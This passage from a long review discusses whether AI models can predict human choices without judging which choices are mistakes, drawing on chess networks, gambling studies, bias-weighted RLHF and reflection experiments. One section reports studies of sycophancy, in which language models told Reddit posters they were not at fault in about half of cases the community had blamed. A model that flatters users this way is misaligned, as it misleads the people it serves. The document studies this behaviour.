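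Tang and colleagues came closer to such a probe when they trained one to recover Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. It worked better when Maia-2 was imitating stronger players, and it worked less well on activity from after the network takes ratings into account than on activity from before. They suggest the network may be adjusting for human imperfection. If so, the information closest to a judgment of error is weakest when Maia-2 is imitating the players who blunder most.

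Even a very accurate probe wouldn't show that its labels were right. Suppose the two advisers each label the choices in 10,000 gambling problems and train a probe on Centaur's internal activity. One adviser calls taking a sure sum a mistake whenever the gamble has a higher expected value, and the other only when it is more than 300 pounds higher. Both rules use only numbers in the problem, so both probes could be accurate. But they would label the sure choice in the first 1979 problem differently, because the difference there is 200 pounds.

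### Judging moves by results or ratings

We could also use Maia to judge moves without an engine. All three versions of Maia predict who will win as well as which move a player will make, because they also trained on the results of the games. We could check how much a move lowers the player's predicted chance of winning and call it a blunder if the drop is large. Monroe and colleagues show that such predictions can be a good guide to moves. They trained a network with the same design on games that an engine had played against itself. Its rating was higher when it chose the move with the best predicted result (2466) than when it chose the move it predicted was most likely (2374).

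This method rates moves by the results of games, and its ratings would sometimes differ from Stockfish's. Suppose a beginner gives up a bishop for an attack that a master could easily stop but other beginners never stop. Stockfish would mark the move as a blunder, while a network trained on beginners' games might predict that the move usually wins.

Another method is to compare predictions for players with different ratings. If Maia-2 predicts that a beginner will take a pawn and an expert will save her queen, taking the pawn is probably a mistake. Tang and colleagues found that in about 22% of positions, Maia-2's prediction switches from a worse move to the best one as the rating rises, and doesn't switch back. The method can't identify mistakes that experts also make.

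Both methods assume that players want to win. This is usually a safe assumption in chess, where the rules define a win and ratings reward it. But a father might leave his queen undefended so that his young daughter can take it. The move would count as a blunder by Stockfish's evaluation or by comparison with experts, even though he intended to lose the queen.

People who choose between gambles don't have ratings. We could rank them by how much money they make, but only if money is all they want, and the second adviser denies that it is.

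### Using a standard and forecasting badly

A model can also apply a standard almost perfectly and still predict people poorly. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models available in 2024 to predict choices in up to 9,831 gambling problems, each of which at least 15 people had answered.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its forecasts of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the option with the highest expected value, but only 0.61 with the choices people actually made. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule, so the forecasts followed it far more closely than people did. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

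Reasoning didn't clearly improve the forecasts. It raised the correlation between GPT-4-Turbo's forecasts and people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but it raised the average squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. The error probably rose because the forecasts made with reasoning were all or nothing. If 60% of people take a gamble, a forecast of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for a forecast of 50%.

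Without reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo made a different kind of error. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of human choice, including prospect theory and models based on regret, to its answers. The best fit was a mixture in which GPT-4-Turbo sometimes used the probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them.

More data about people can improve predictions of these choices, even without a better grasp of expected value. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple machine-learning models did well at predicting choices from the same collection of problems, and a language model fine-tuned on those choices did about as well.

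Newer models can predict some kinds of choice much better. In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) tested several on the horizon task, which researchers had also used to test Centaur. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 predicted people's choices with an NLL of 0.390, slightly better than the 0.400 of a psychological model fitted to other participants. Haiku was given each participant's earlier choices, but GPT-4o was not given them for the gambles, so the two results don't show how much of the improvement comes from better models. Ge and colleagues found that newer reasoning models still follow expected value closely when they choose between gambles themselves, but these models may not predict that people will do the same.

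### Agreeing with people about what others want

Liu and colleagues also tested the same models on the reverse task, inferring what someone wants from what she chose. In one version, a person picks one group of sweets from several, and the observer judges how strongly this suggests that she likes sweet X. Taking X instead of both A and B suggests that she likes X a lot, while taking X when nothing else is available suggests very little. The language models compared 47 such choices two at a time, in 1,081 pairs, and the researchers turned the answers into a ranking.

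With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets. The model therefore agreed closely with people about how to interpret other people's choices, even though it misjudged what people would choose.

Both rankings were also close to those from a formula that assumes people usually choose what they like best. It takes the Boltzmann model and works backwards with Bayes' rule:

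P(wants | choice) ∝ P(choice | wants) × P(wants).

Suppose A and B are each worth 1 to the woman, and X is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. She takes X instead of A and B together. With β = 1, the chance of this choice is 27% if X is worth 1 and 88% if it is worth 4. The probability that X is worth 4 therefore rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%.

But if she grabbed the nearest sweets without looking, her choice is no evidence of what she likes, and the probability should stay at 50%. Two observers who both assume she chose carefully will agree on 77%, and both will be wrong. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ranking with people's rankings and with formulas, but not with what any chooser liked. A correlation of 0.97 therefore shows that GPT-4o interprets choices as people do, which could help it in conversation, but it doesn't show that the interpretation is correct.

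An observer that assumes people choose well tends to explain mistakes as preferences. If it didn't know the shopper had misread the price of the coffee, it would infer that she wanted the more expensive jar.

### Doing a task well and predicting people

If predicting errors required knowing the right answer, models that predict people well on a task should also do the task well. Hou compared the two abilities on three tasks, using seven open models and one commercial model, Jev. Five are "System One" models, which return a choice in a single step without writing out reasoning. The table shows selected results. A higher score means better performance on the task, and a lower NLL means better prediction of people.

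| Task | Model | Score when doing the task | NLL when predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | Nox | 32.1% correct | 1.552 |
| Card sorting | Minitaur | 28.2% correct | 1.344 |
| Card sorting | Guessing | 25.0% correct | 1.386 |
| Horizon | Nox | 56.2 points | 0.408 |
| Horizon | Minitaur | 53.9 points | 0.409 |
| Horizon | Guessing | 50.0 points | 0.693 |
| Mouselab | Qwen | 17.4 points | 2.464 |
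| Mouselab | Nox | 3.8 points | 1.619 |
| Mouselab | Guessing | 7.0 points | 1.634 |

On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, Nox performed the task best among the open models but predicted people's choices worse than guessing would. Minitaur, a smaller model trained on the same collection of experiments as Centaur, predicted people best. On the horizon task, Nox was the best open model both at performing the task and at predicting people.

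The card-sorting result is fragile. None of the open models did well compared with people, who sorted 50% of the cards correctly, or with a psychological model fitted to other participants, which predicted people's choices with an NLL of 0.840. The ranking also depends on how the researcher turns a model's probabilities into a choice. When Hou had every model take its most probable option, Minitaur, which predicted people best, also sorted best, with 34.3% correct.

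The open models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. Claude models that could reason before answering got 64% to 66% right on a sample of 74 card-sorting decisions. Hou gives no complete score for how well the Claude models predict people's sorting, so the difference between sorting and predicting may not hold for larger models.

Knowledge of errors isn't needed to explain the agreement on the horizon task, because people play it fairly well. The psychological model fitted to their choices picks the better option about 75% of the time, so a model that can find the better option will usually predict their choices correctly. In card sorting, people are wrong half the time, and when they are, a model has to predict which wrong card they will choose.

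The horizon results also weaken the first step of the argument, that accurate forecasts require a representation of the bias. In one part of the experiment, people had seen one option less often than the other. They chose the less familiar option 10 percentage points more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. The models' predictions changed by −0.5 to 2.6 points. Even the best predictors mostly missed this pattern, because it affects only a few of the choices they are scored on.

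The Mouselab comparison isn't fair, though it seems to show the widest gap between doing a task well and predicting people. Participants pay to reveal rewards along several routes before they choose one. Hou removed the payment when the models did the task themselves. Qwen revealed nearly everything and earned the most, but its predictions of people were much worse than guessing. Revealing everything is sensible when it is free and may be wasteful when it costs money, so the best strategy was different for the people and the models. A fair test would charge the models as well.

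### Beliefs, preferences and the word "bias"

The second step of the argument treats every bias as a departure from a standard, but researchers also use "bias" for any pattern that people typically show. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models many experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Some, like the Linda problem, were about beliefs, and others, like the 1979 problems, were about preferences.

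Bini and colleagues found that large advanced models often gave rational answers on belief tasks, but that answers on preference tasks became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced. Ge and colleagues' results for gambles suggest the opposite, perhaps because Bini and colleagues used a much wider range of experiments.

The difference matters because belief tasks often have an answer key and preference tasks often don't. An earlier abstract of *Behavioral Economics of AI* described the answers to preference tasks as "increasingly irrational and human-like". The 2026 abstract still describes them as "human-like" but not as "irrational". Comparing the answers with people's is enough to support "human-like", but "irrational" also requires a standard of rationality.

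Bini and colleagues also found that asking models to make rational decisions reduced their biases. The models could therefore apply some standard when asked. That doesn't show that they need the standard to predict people's choices, though a defender of the argument might count it as support. Language models learn from textbooks and articles that explain expected value and the conjunction rule, as well as from records of what people do. Like the teacher who learned fractions before she met the pupil, a model may well have learned a standard from those texts.

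A model can also be given the label and still repeat the bias. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They offered GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 a series of coin tosses that could win $6 or lose a varying amount. Someone who turns down a toss that could win $6 or lose $5 is loss averse, since the toss earns 50 cents on average.

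Before the tosses, the models read a summary of one of three reviews of earlier research. One review estimated that people give losses 1.96 times as much weight as gains, another 1.31 times, and the third 1.07 times. The more loss aversion the review reported, the more the models showed in their own choices, even when the text described loss aversion as a bias.

Yechiam and Tarabeih may have encouraged this by telling the models to answer using only the information provided, which a model could reasonably take as a request to choose as the people in the research had chosen. A model that did so might still have been able to say that turning down the $6 toss was a mistake, but Yechiam and Tarabeih didn't ask the models to judge the choice.

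## How well language models identify mistakes when asked

Other researchers have asked language models directly whether a choice is a mistake. A model could learn to answer from text in which people call choices mistakes. A record of the 1979 choices contains no such judgments, but a textbook might say that people gave too much weight to a guarantee, and a critic might reply that they were entitled to. The general-purpose models behind chatbots were trained on both textbooks and replies like this.

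In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) expect language models to be better at recognising biases than at avoiding them. Models are trained on many texts that explain what is wrong with the usual answer to the Linda problem, but they also pick up human biases from the rest of their training text.

### Verdicts are behaviour too

Written judgments about people's choices are also human behavior, and a language model can learn to predict them. It can predict that most economists would call a choice a mistake, but the choice is a mistake only if those economists are right. Treating their judgments as reliable is therefore a normative assumption.

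It is often a reasonable one, since people agree about many mistakes. But Armstrong and Mindermann list reasons for caution. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, an older puzzle with the same structure as the two 1979 problems. The order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and people tend to overlook their own biases.

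On one Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users reply and vote. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested language models on 2,000 posts in which the community had blamed the poster. On average, the models told posters they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

That could be flattery, so *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by giving models two versions of each conflict, one in the first person, as its author wrote it, and one as a neutral account in the third person. A case scores 1 if the model blames the author less in the first-person version, 0 if it blames the author more, and 0.5 if the verdict stays the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they hardly favoured the author. Llama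 4 Scout averaged 0.56, the score a model would get if it blamed the author less in 12 of every 100 first-person versions and gave the same verdict in the rest.

A consistent verdict can still be wrong, and for these posts it is hard to say what would make a verdict right. Isley and colleagues also showed some of the posts to 200 people. When the top Reddit comment and the model had both blamed a post's author, these readers still disagreed 27% of the time. Some of the 51% may therefore be honest disagreement with the community.

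A model's verdicts also change with the prompt, as its own choices do. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive to the author's point of view, an instruction meant to change its tone, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. The shift almost disappeared when the model decided on its verdict first and then rewrote the reply.

Training a model on text that includes verdicts isn't enough to make it give sensible ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used the same kind of post to test models at several stages of training. Base models gave nearly the same label whatever the post described. This result may understate what they learned, because base models haven't been trained to answer questions.

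### Giving less weight to suspect preferences

Horter and colleagues put a model's verdicts to practical use. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses and pick the one they prefer, a reward model learns to score responses as those people would, and the chatbot learns to write responses that score well. If people prefer the wrong answer to the Linda problem, the chatbot learns to give that answer.

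The reward model usually relies on the Boltzmann model, with the same rationality β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model, the judge, how likely it is that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β separately for each comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where D is the judge's estimate, θ is the threshold at which a response becomes suspect, and k controls how sharply β falls around that threshold. In their larger experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A response with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The closer β is to 0, the less the comparison changes the reward model.

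Suppose three people choose the biased answer to a question and one chooses the correct answer. With equal weights, the biased answer wins three to one. If the judge gives each biased choice a weight of 0.05 and the correct choice a weight of 0.95, the correct answer wins 0.95 to 0.15.

The judge has to assess the response, not just the question. A correct answer to the Linda problem is especially useful for training because the person who gave it avoided a well-known mistake. A judge that discounts every answer to a tempting question would discount this one too. When Horter and colleagues tried this on their smaller set of questions, the trained model answered correctly 9.4% of the time, about the same as with no adjustment. Judging only the response raised this to 54.6%.

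Horter and colleagues took questions that each had a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on these preferences. The table shows how often the trained model gave the correct answer on 2,900 test questions from the larger set, including results for other mixtures of preferences. Before this training, the model was right 42.4% of the time.

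| Correct to biased preferences | Same β for every comparison | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The improvement depended on the judge's accuracy. Horter and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.84 between the judge's accuracy on each type of bias and the gain from using it. For the 21 types on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, close to chance, the gain was at most one point.

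### What the judges got right

GPT-5.2 Thinking judged the answers in the smaller set, which has 205 questions about eight biases. It gave the biased answer a higher bias score than the correct one in 98.0% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, and in more than 93% of pairs for each type of bias.

A model can get this impressive result by solving the questions. Each pair contains one correct answer, so a model that knows which it is can mark the other as biased. For example, one question asks whether more eight-letter words have "e" as their sixth letter or end in "ness". Every eight-letter word that ends in "ness" also has "e" as its sixth letter, so the "ness" group can't be larger. A model can work this out and mark "ness" as the mistake without knowing anything about human psychology.

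Older models did much worse on these questions. In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), who created the set, found that GPT-4 answered 33.2% correctly. This rose to 68.3% when they asked it to define cognitive bias and look for examples in its reasoning, and to 79.0% when they named the particular bias. When asked which bias a question contained, GPT-4o named the right one 65.9% of the time and a broader category or synonym another 14.6%. It recognised every sunk cost question, where money already spent tempts people to continue, but fewer than half of those about regression, where an unusual result is followed by a more ordinary one.

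Part of GPT-4's improvement was in giving the answer the researchers wanted. In one question, 35% of a technology company's employees are engineers and 65% are salespeople. An employee has won a technology innovation competition, and the model must say which department the winner probably comes from. The expected answer is sales, because there are more salespeople. GPT-4 first chose engineering, on the grounds that engineers are more likely to win such a competition. It switched to sales once the prompt mentioned the base rate fallacy, which means ignoring how common each group is.

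GPT-4's first answer was probably better. If an engineer is twice as likely to win as a salesperson, the chance that the winner is an engineer is

(0.35 × 2) / (0.35 × 2 + 0.65) = 52%.

The answer key is right only if an engineer's chance of winning is less than about 1.9 times a salesperson's, which seems unlikely in a contest about technology. A judge that agrees with this key has learned to treat a particular kind of answer as suspect, even when it is sensible. Another question in the set is about which virtual reality glasses "you" would consider buying, and the answer surely depends on who you are.

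### Labels and reversed verdicts

The larger set comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues. It has 30,000 tests of 30 biases in 200 management scenarios, and GPT-4o filled in the details. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 tests by hand and found flaws in three.

Most of these tests have no correct answer, unlike the question about eight-letter words. In one, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. A second version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. Someone who answers 40% to the first version and 70% to the second has let an arbitrary number influence her, which psychologists call anchoring. The bias score is the difference divided by the larger answer, here 30/70, or 0.43. It shows that the two answers are inconsistent, but not that 40% is the right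 budget.

For each test, Horter and colleagues treated the option with the lowest bias score as correct and the option with the highest as biased. This uses a measure of inconsistency to decide which answer is correct. Some of the biases are also open to dispute, including loss aversion and status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are). A manager who keeps a slightly expensive supplier may be biased, or switching may not be worth her time.

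Here the judge was a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions. Horter and colleagues gave it both answers, in both orders, and had it pick the more biased one. For some biases it was wrong more often than right, so they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to identify those biases, and reversed its verdicts on them. If a judge is right about 6 examples out of 20, reversing its verdicts makes it right about 14. After the reversals, the judge was right on 82.2% of pairs, and better than chance on 24 of the 29 biases tested.

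The reversal shows that a model can distinguish two kinds of answer without correctly identifying which kind is mistaken. Mistral could reliably sort some of the pairs, but it reversed the labels, and people had to correct them. As with probes trained on the two advisers' labels, the verdicts depend on who supplied the labels.

### Whether this is paternalism

Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which their biases can hide. They acknowledge that it is awkward to claim that someone's true preference differs from the one she expressed, and that letting a language model overrule people risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They also argue that shortcuts that help a person decide quickly shouldn't be copied without scrutiny into a chatbot whose answers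 many people will accept with little question.

The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, because few people who want to know which statement is more probable would want a chatbot to break the conjunction rule. It is weaker for loss aversion. Studies can show that people are loss averse, but calling this less rational also requires an assumption about how much a loss should matter. The experiments also didn't test any real person's aims, so they can't show whether the method would recover what a particular annotator wanted.

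### Verdicts on real decisions

A language model's judgments of real decisions are easier to test in medicine, because patients usually want to get well and doctors share many standards of good care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that used a language model to review clinicians' decisions as they worked. In a study of 39,849 patient visits to 106 clinicians at 15 Penda Health clinics, clinicians who had the system made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

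This is good evidence that a model can point out mistakes in time for people to correct them. Language models that reviewed the records found a larger difference between the two groups than physicians did. GPT-4.1, for example, counted 22% fewer treatment errors and 19% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with the system. The models may have detected errors that the physicians missed, or they may have been biased towards decisions that another language model had influenced.

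Biases are harder to find in what people write, because a text rarely gives all the information its writer had. *Cognitive Bias Detection Using Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2025) notes that few studies had tested language models on this task. It cites one, by Atreides and Kelley, in which models reliably detected 188 biases and did better than people. Even when a label such as "confirmation bias" describes a passage well, the writer may have made the right decision.

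### Knowing the answer but misjudging the students

None of these studies asked the same model to forecast how often people would make each mistake. Exam questions can be used to test models on both tasks, since they have an answer key and a record of how students did. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the American SAT. They gave the models the correct answers, so the models didn't have to solve the questions.

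The models' estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the difficulty real students experienced. GPT-5's correlation was 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44. The more advanced models tended to underestimate how hard the questions were for students. Prompting models to imagine a weak, average or strong student had mixed effects, although averaging the estimates across these prompts raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47.

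In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people complete six classic decision tasks with a chatbot. They gave language models each person's demographic details and earlier conversation, and asked them to predict the person's decisions. Models in the GPT-4 family predicted these decisions better than GPT-5 did and reproduced people's biases more faithfully.

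A model can therefore have the correct answers and still fail to predict which questions people will get wrong. A teacher who had forgotten what it was like to find fractions difficult would have the same trouble predicting her pupils' mistakes.

### A test that separates judging from forecasting

A fair comparison would score both abilities on the same questions. For each question, the model would forecast what share of people choose each answer, and researchers would score the forecast by its negative log-likelihood (NLL). The model would identify the mistaken answer in a separate conversation, so that one task doesn't influence the other, and researchers would check its response against an answer key.

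A model's score depends heavily on which questions are chosen. Suppose each question has two answers, and a model has learned only which one people choose more often. It could always call the less common answer the mistake. If the majority is right on 90 of 100 questions, the model would score 90% overall without any information about what makes an answer correct, but 0% on the ten questions where most people are wrong.

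A set of well-known trick questions has the opposite weakness. If most people get nearly every question wrong, a model can score well by calling the most common answer the mistake. This is a reason for caution about GPT-5.2 Thinking's 98%, because Zhong and colleagues wrote their questions to tempt people into particular errors.

| Questions on which most people are right | Score for "rare means mistaken" | Score for "common means mistaken" |
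|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 90% |

The test should therefore include many common mistakes and rare correct choices as well as the usual cases, and researchers should report the scores for each group separately. A model that can judge choices will do well on both halves of a balanced set. A model that can identify the correct answers but predicts that everyone will choose them will do well at judging choices but poorly at predicting them.

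Suitable questions already exist. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) uses 3,202 multiple-choice questions in six subjects, with records of how many students chose each answer. On average, 60.5% of students answered correctly, so the set probably contains many questions that most got wrong. Some new questions should be added, because a model may have read the answers to old ones.

Researchers could also reword a question in a way that should change a model's prediction of how people answer but not its judgment of which answer is wrong. When Tversky and Kahneman made clear that "bank teller" includes feminist bank tellers, the share of wrong answers to the Linda problem fell by 25 percentage points. The share a model predicts should fall by about as much, and the model should still judge the same answer to be a mistake.

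Changing a question can also reverse the correct verdict while hardly changing the forecast. In one of Zhong and colleagues' questions, a company has spent $8 million on a project and must spend another $4 million to finish it, after which it would earn $7 million. Finishing may look like the sunk cost fallacy, but it is the better choice because it would earn $3 million more than the remaining cost. If the remaining cost were $9 million, finishing would lose $2 million and the verdict should reverse. The forecast should change only as much as people's choices do, and people who hate to abandon a project might hardly change theirs.

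This design needs an answer key, so it can't determine who is right about the sure 3,000 pounds. It could still test whether a model applies a standard correctly once someone supplies one. The model should label the woman's choice a mistake if it is told that she wants the highest average payoff, but not if it is told that she needs the 3,000 pounds for rent. If it is told neither, it should respond with a question about what she wants, and the test should count that as a correct answer.

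## Whether judging mistakes can be turned into a prediction task

We have no answer key to check whether the woman who took the sure 3,000 pounds made a mistake, but we could ask her to think again. Suppose we show her that her two answers conflict under expected utility theory, give her a day to consider the arguments on both sides, and let her choose again. She has treated her first choice as a mistake if she now takes the gamble, and stood by it if she keeps the sure sum.

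The best defense of prediction may be to define a mistake as a choice that the person would reverse after more information, time or argument. Judging a choice would then mean predicting what the person would choose after such reflection. Researchers could ask people to reconsider, count how many change their minds, and score a model's forecasts by negative log-likelihood (NLL) as usual.

Armstrong and Mindermann could accept most of this, because the policy they give their observer already covers what she would do after hearing an argument. The reply adds a normative assumption, that her later choice is a better guide to what she wants than her earlier one. It depends on four premises:

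1. We can describe the improved conditions without first deciding which choices are correct.
2. Under those conditions, the person would settle on one choice.
3. Researchers have records of people revising their choices, or can extrapolate from the records they have.
4. The revised choice has authority over the original, so if the two differ, the original was the mistake.

All four hold for the shopper who misread the price of the coffee. The improved condition is reading the label correctly, nearly everyone in her position would then switch jars, and she would agree that she had made a mistake. Choices between gambles are harder cases, and economists have been asking people to reconsider them since the 1950s.

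### Savage changes his mind

Over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage two hypothetical choices. Savage was there to present his axioms for expected utility theory, and his answers violated one of them. Savage later published a version of the choices with prizes in dollars, in which each gamble is a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

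| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He then noticed that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under Gambles 1 and 2, and the same under Gambles 3 and 4. By his sure-thing principle, an outcome that is the same under both options shouldn't affect the choice between them. Without those tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Both choices then depend on whether he would swap a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

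Savage admitted that he still felt drawn to his original answers. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct his reasoning and find it coherent. He looked at the gambles in a new way and found that he preferred a different one, rather than arguing that rational people must obey the axiom and so he must too. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that people can correct their own choices in this way, but that this doesn't show economists can identify errors in other people's choices.

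Someone else could study the same tickets and keep both original answers. Allais thought a prudent person had good reason to consider tickets 12 to 100, because in Gamble 1 they help guarantee that she wins something. More time and information wouldn't necessarily lead Savage and Allais to agree, since both already understood the gambles.

### Arguments for both sides

Before Kahneman and Tversky claimed that people normally correct such choices, researchers had tested the idea, with mixed results. In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, MacCrimmon (1968) gave 38 business people several problems, including a variant of Allais's. They then read two answers, supposedly from other participants, one defending Savage's pair of choices and the other Allais's. They wrote down which answer they preferred and why, then discussed their choices with the experimenter.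 In these interviews they moved towards Savage's position. However, an interviewer who tries only to explain an argument may also make it more persuasive.

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problems with hypothetical money. Anyone who broke Savage's principle read an argument for it, and anyone who followed it read an argument for Allais's answers. When they chose again, 17 of the 29 gave Allais's answers. In a second experiment, 39 other people read and rated the arguments before making any choices. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but mostly chose as Savage recommended. A model would need data on whether people read the arguments before or after their first choice to forecast these reflective choices.

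Both groups were small and no money was at stake. Humphrey and Kruse later repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real payments, and also found that many people kept breaking the principle. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) discusses this result.

| First choices | Argument read | Followed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
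|---|---|---|---|
| 87 people followed the principle | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| 60 people broke it | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

The arguments changed many individual choices, yet the number of people breaking the principle rose only from 60 to 61. If a mistake is a choice that someone reverses after reading an argument, then 32 people had made a mistake by breaking the principle and 33 by following it. Each person had read only the argument against their own answers, which may have affected how they reacted, but in a separate experiment by Kruse, reading both arguments made no detectable difference to whether people switched.

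### Letting people choose their own rules

People may give an argument too much weight because it comes from an experimenter. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) avoided this by asking people which rules they wanted to follow and then showing them where they had broken those rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake much as the reply does, as a violation that a person wouldn't stand by once she understood the rule and what her choices imply.

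Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw six rules, with coloured circles standing for gambles. One was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, the rule chooses A over C for you. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them, possibly for real money, or to make that choice themselves. They then made 33 choices between gambles that the researchers selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they reviewed each conflict between a rule they wanted and the gambles they had chosen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

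About 85% of participants wanted each rule to choose for them, but wanting a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Another of the six rules was independence: if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B, as long as what happens otherwise is the same in both cases. The common answers to the 1979 problems break this rule, because the second problem amounts to a 25% chance of facing the first.

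Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated this part of the study online with 500 people. They also tested deliberately unappealing rules, to check whether people would follow any rule they were shown. One such rule, the opposite of independence, picks the chance of B for someone who prefers A.

| Rule | Conflicts reviewed | Changed gambles to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
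| All six rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Choosing the same way each time, laboratory | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed their answers in other ways. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistaken choices of gambles and the 13% as mistaken choices of rules. The results support Savage's view for some rules, especially choosing the same way each time, which nobody dropped. The evidence for independence is much weaker, because the most common response was to leave the conflict unresolved.

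Some people may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In one version, participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they selected more rules and had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of the first conflicts for each rule unresolved, and 65% of the last. A forecaster who knew only what participants thought of the rules would not have predicted this increase. It would be odd to say that a choice stopped being a mistake because the person was too tired to correct it.

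The online results for the opposite of independence are harder to explain away. Only 25% of participants selected this rule, but when their choices conflicted with it, they changed the choices to fit it as often as people did for independence. The proposed definition therefore counts their original choices as mistakes for breaking a rule that hardly anyone would defend. Many of these participants may not have understood the rule, since people with lower scores on the comprehension questions were more likely to select it. We can exclude those people, but then a revised choice counts only if the person understood the task.

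Better reasoners didn't clearly favour independence either. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their gambles to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their gambles in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. The lower scorers may have had more genuine errors to correct, or may have been more willing to defer to a rule.

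### The same review under different conditions

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure had made the rules look too attractive. They removed the absurd rules, which could have made the others seem sensible by comparison, and called each remaining rule a "choice assistant". All 237 participants reviewed their choices, whether or not they had wanted the rule or broken it, and they saw all their choices involving a rule together. The gambles also gave people a possible reason to break the rules. In one problem, the same random draw determined what both options would pay:

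| Option | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options have a 20% chance of paying €30, but A has a 42% chance of paying €9 and B only 38%. A is therefore better by first-order stochastic dominance, the rule that you should take an option if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some. But in the last column, someone who chose A gets nothing and sees that B would have paid €30. A person who would hate that could choose B on purpose. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose B.

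Herweg and colleagues examined 948 pairs of a person and a rule. They called a violation a mistake if the person later changed the gambles to fit the rule and endorsed it, and intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and rejected it. Of the 240 violations that met one of these definitions, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common only for the dominance rule.

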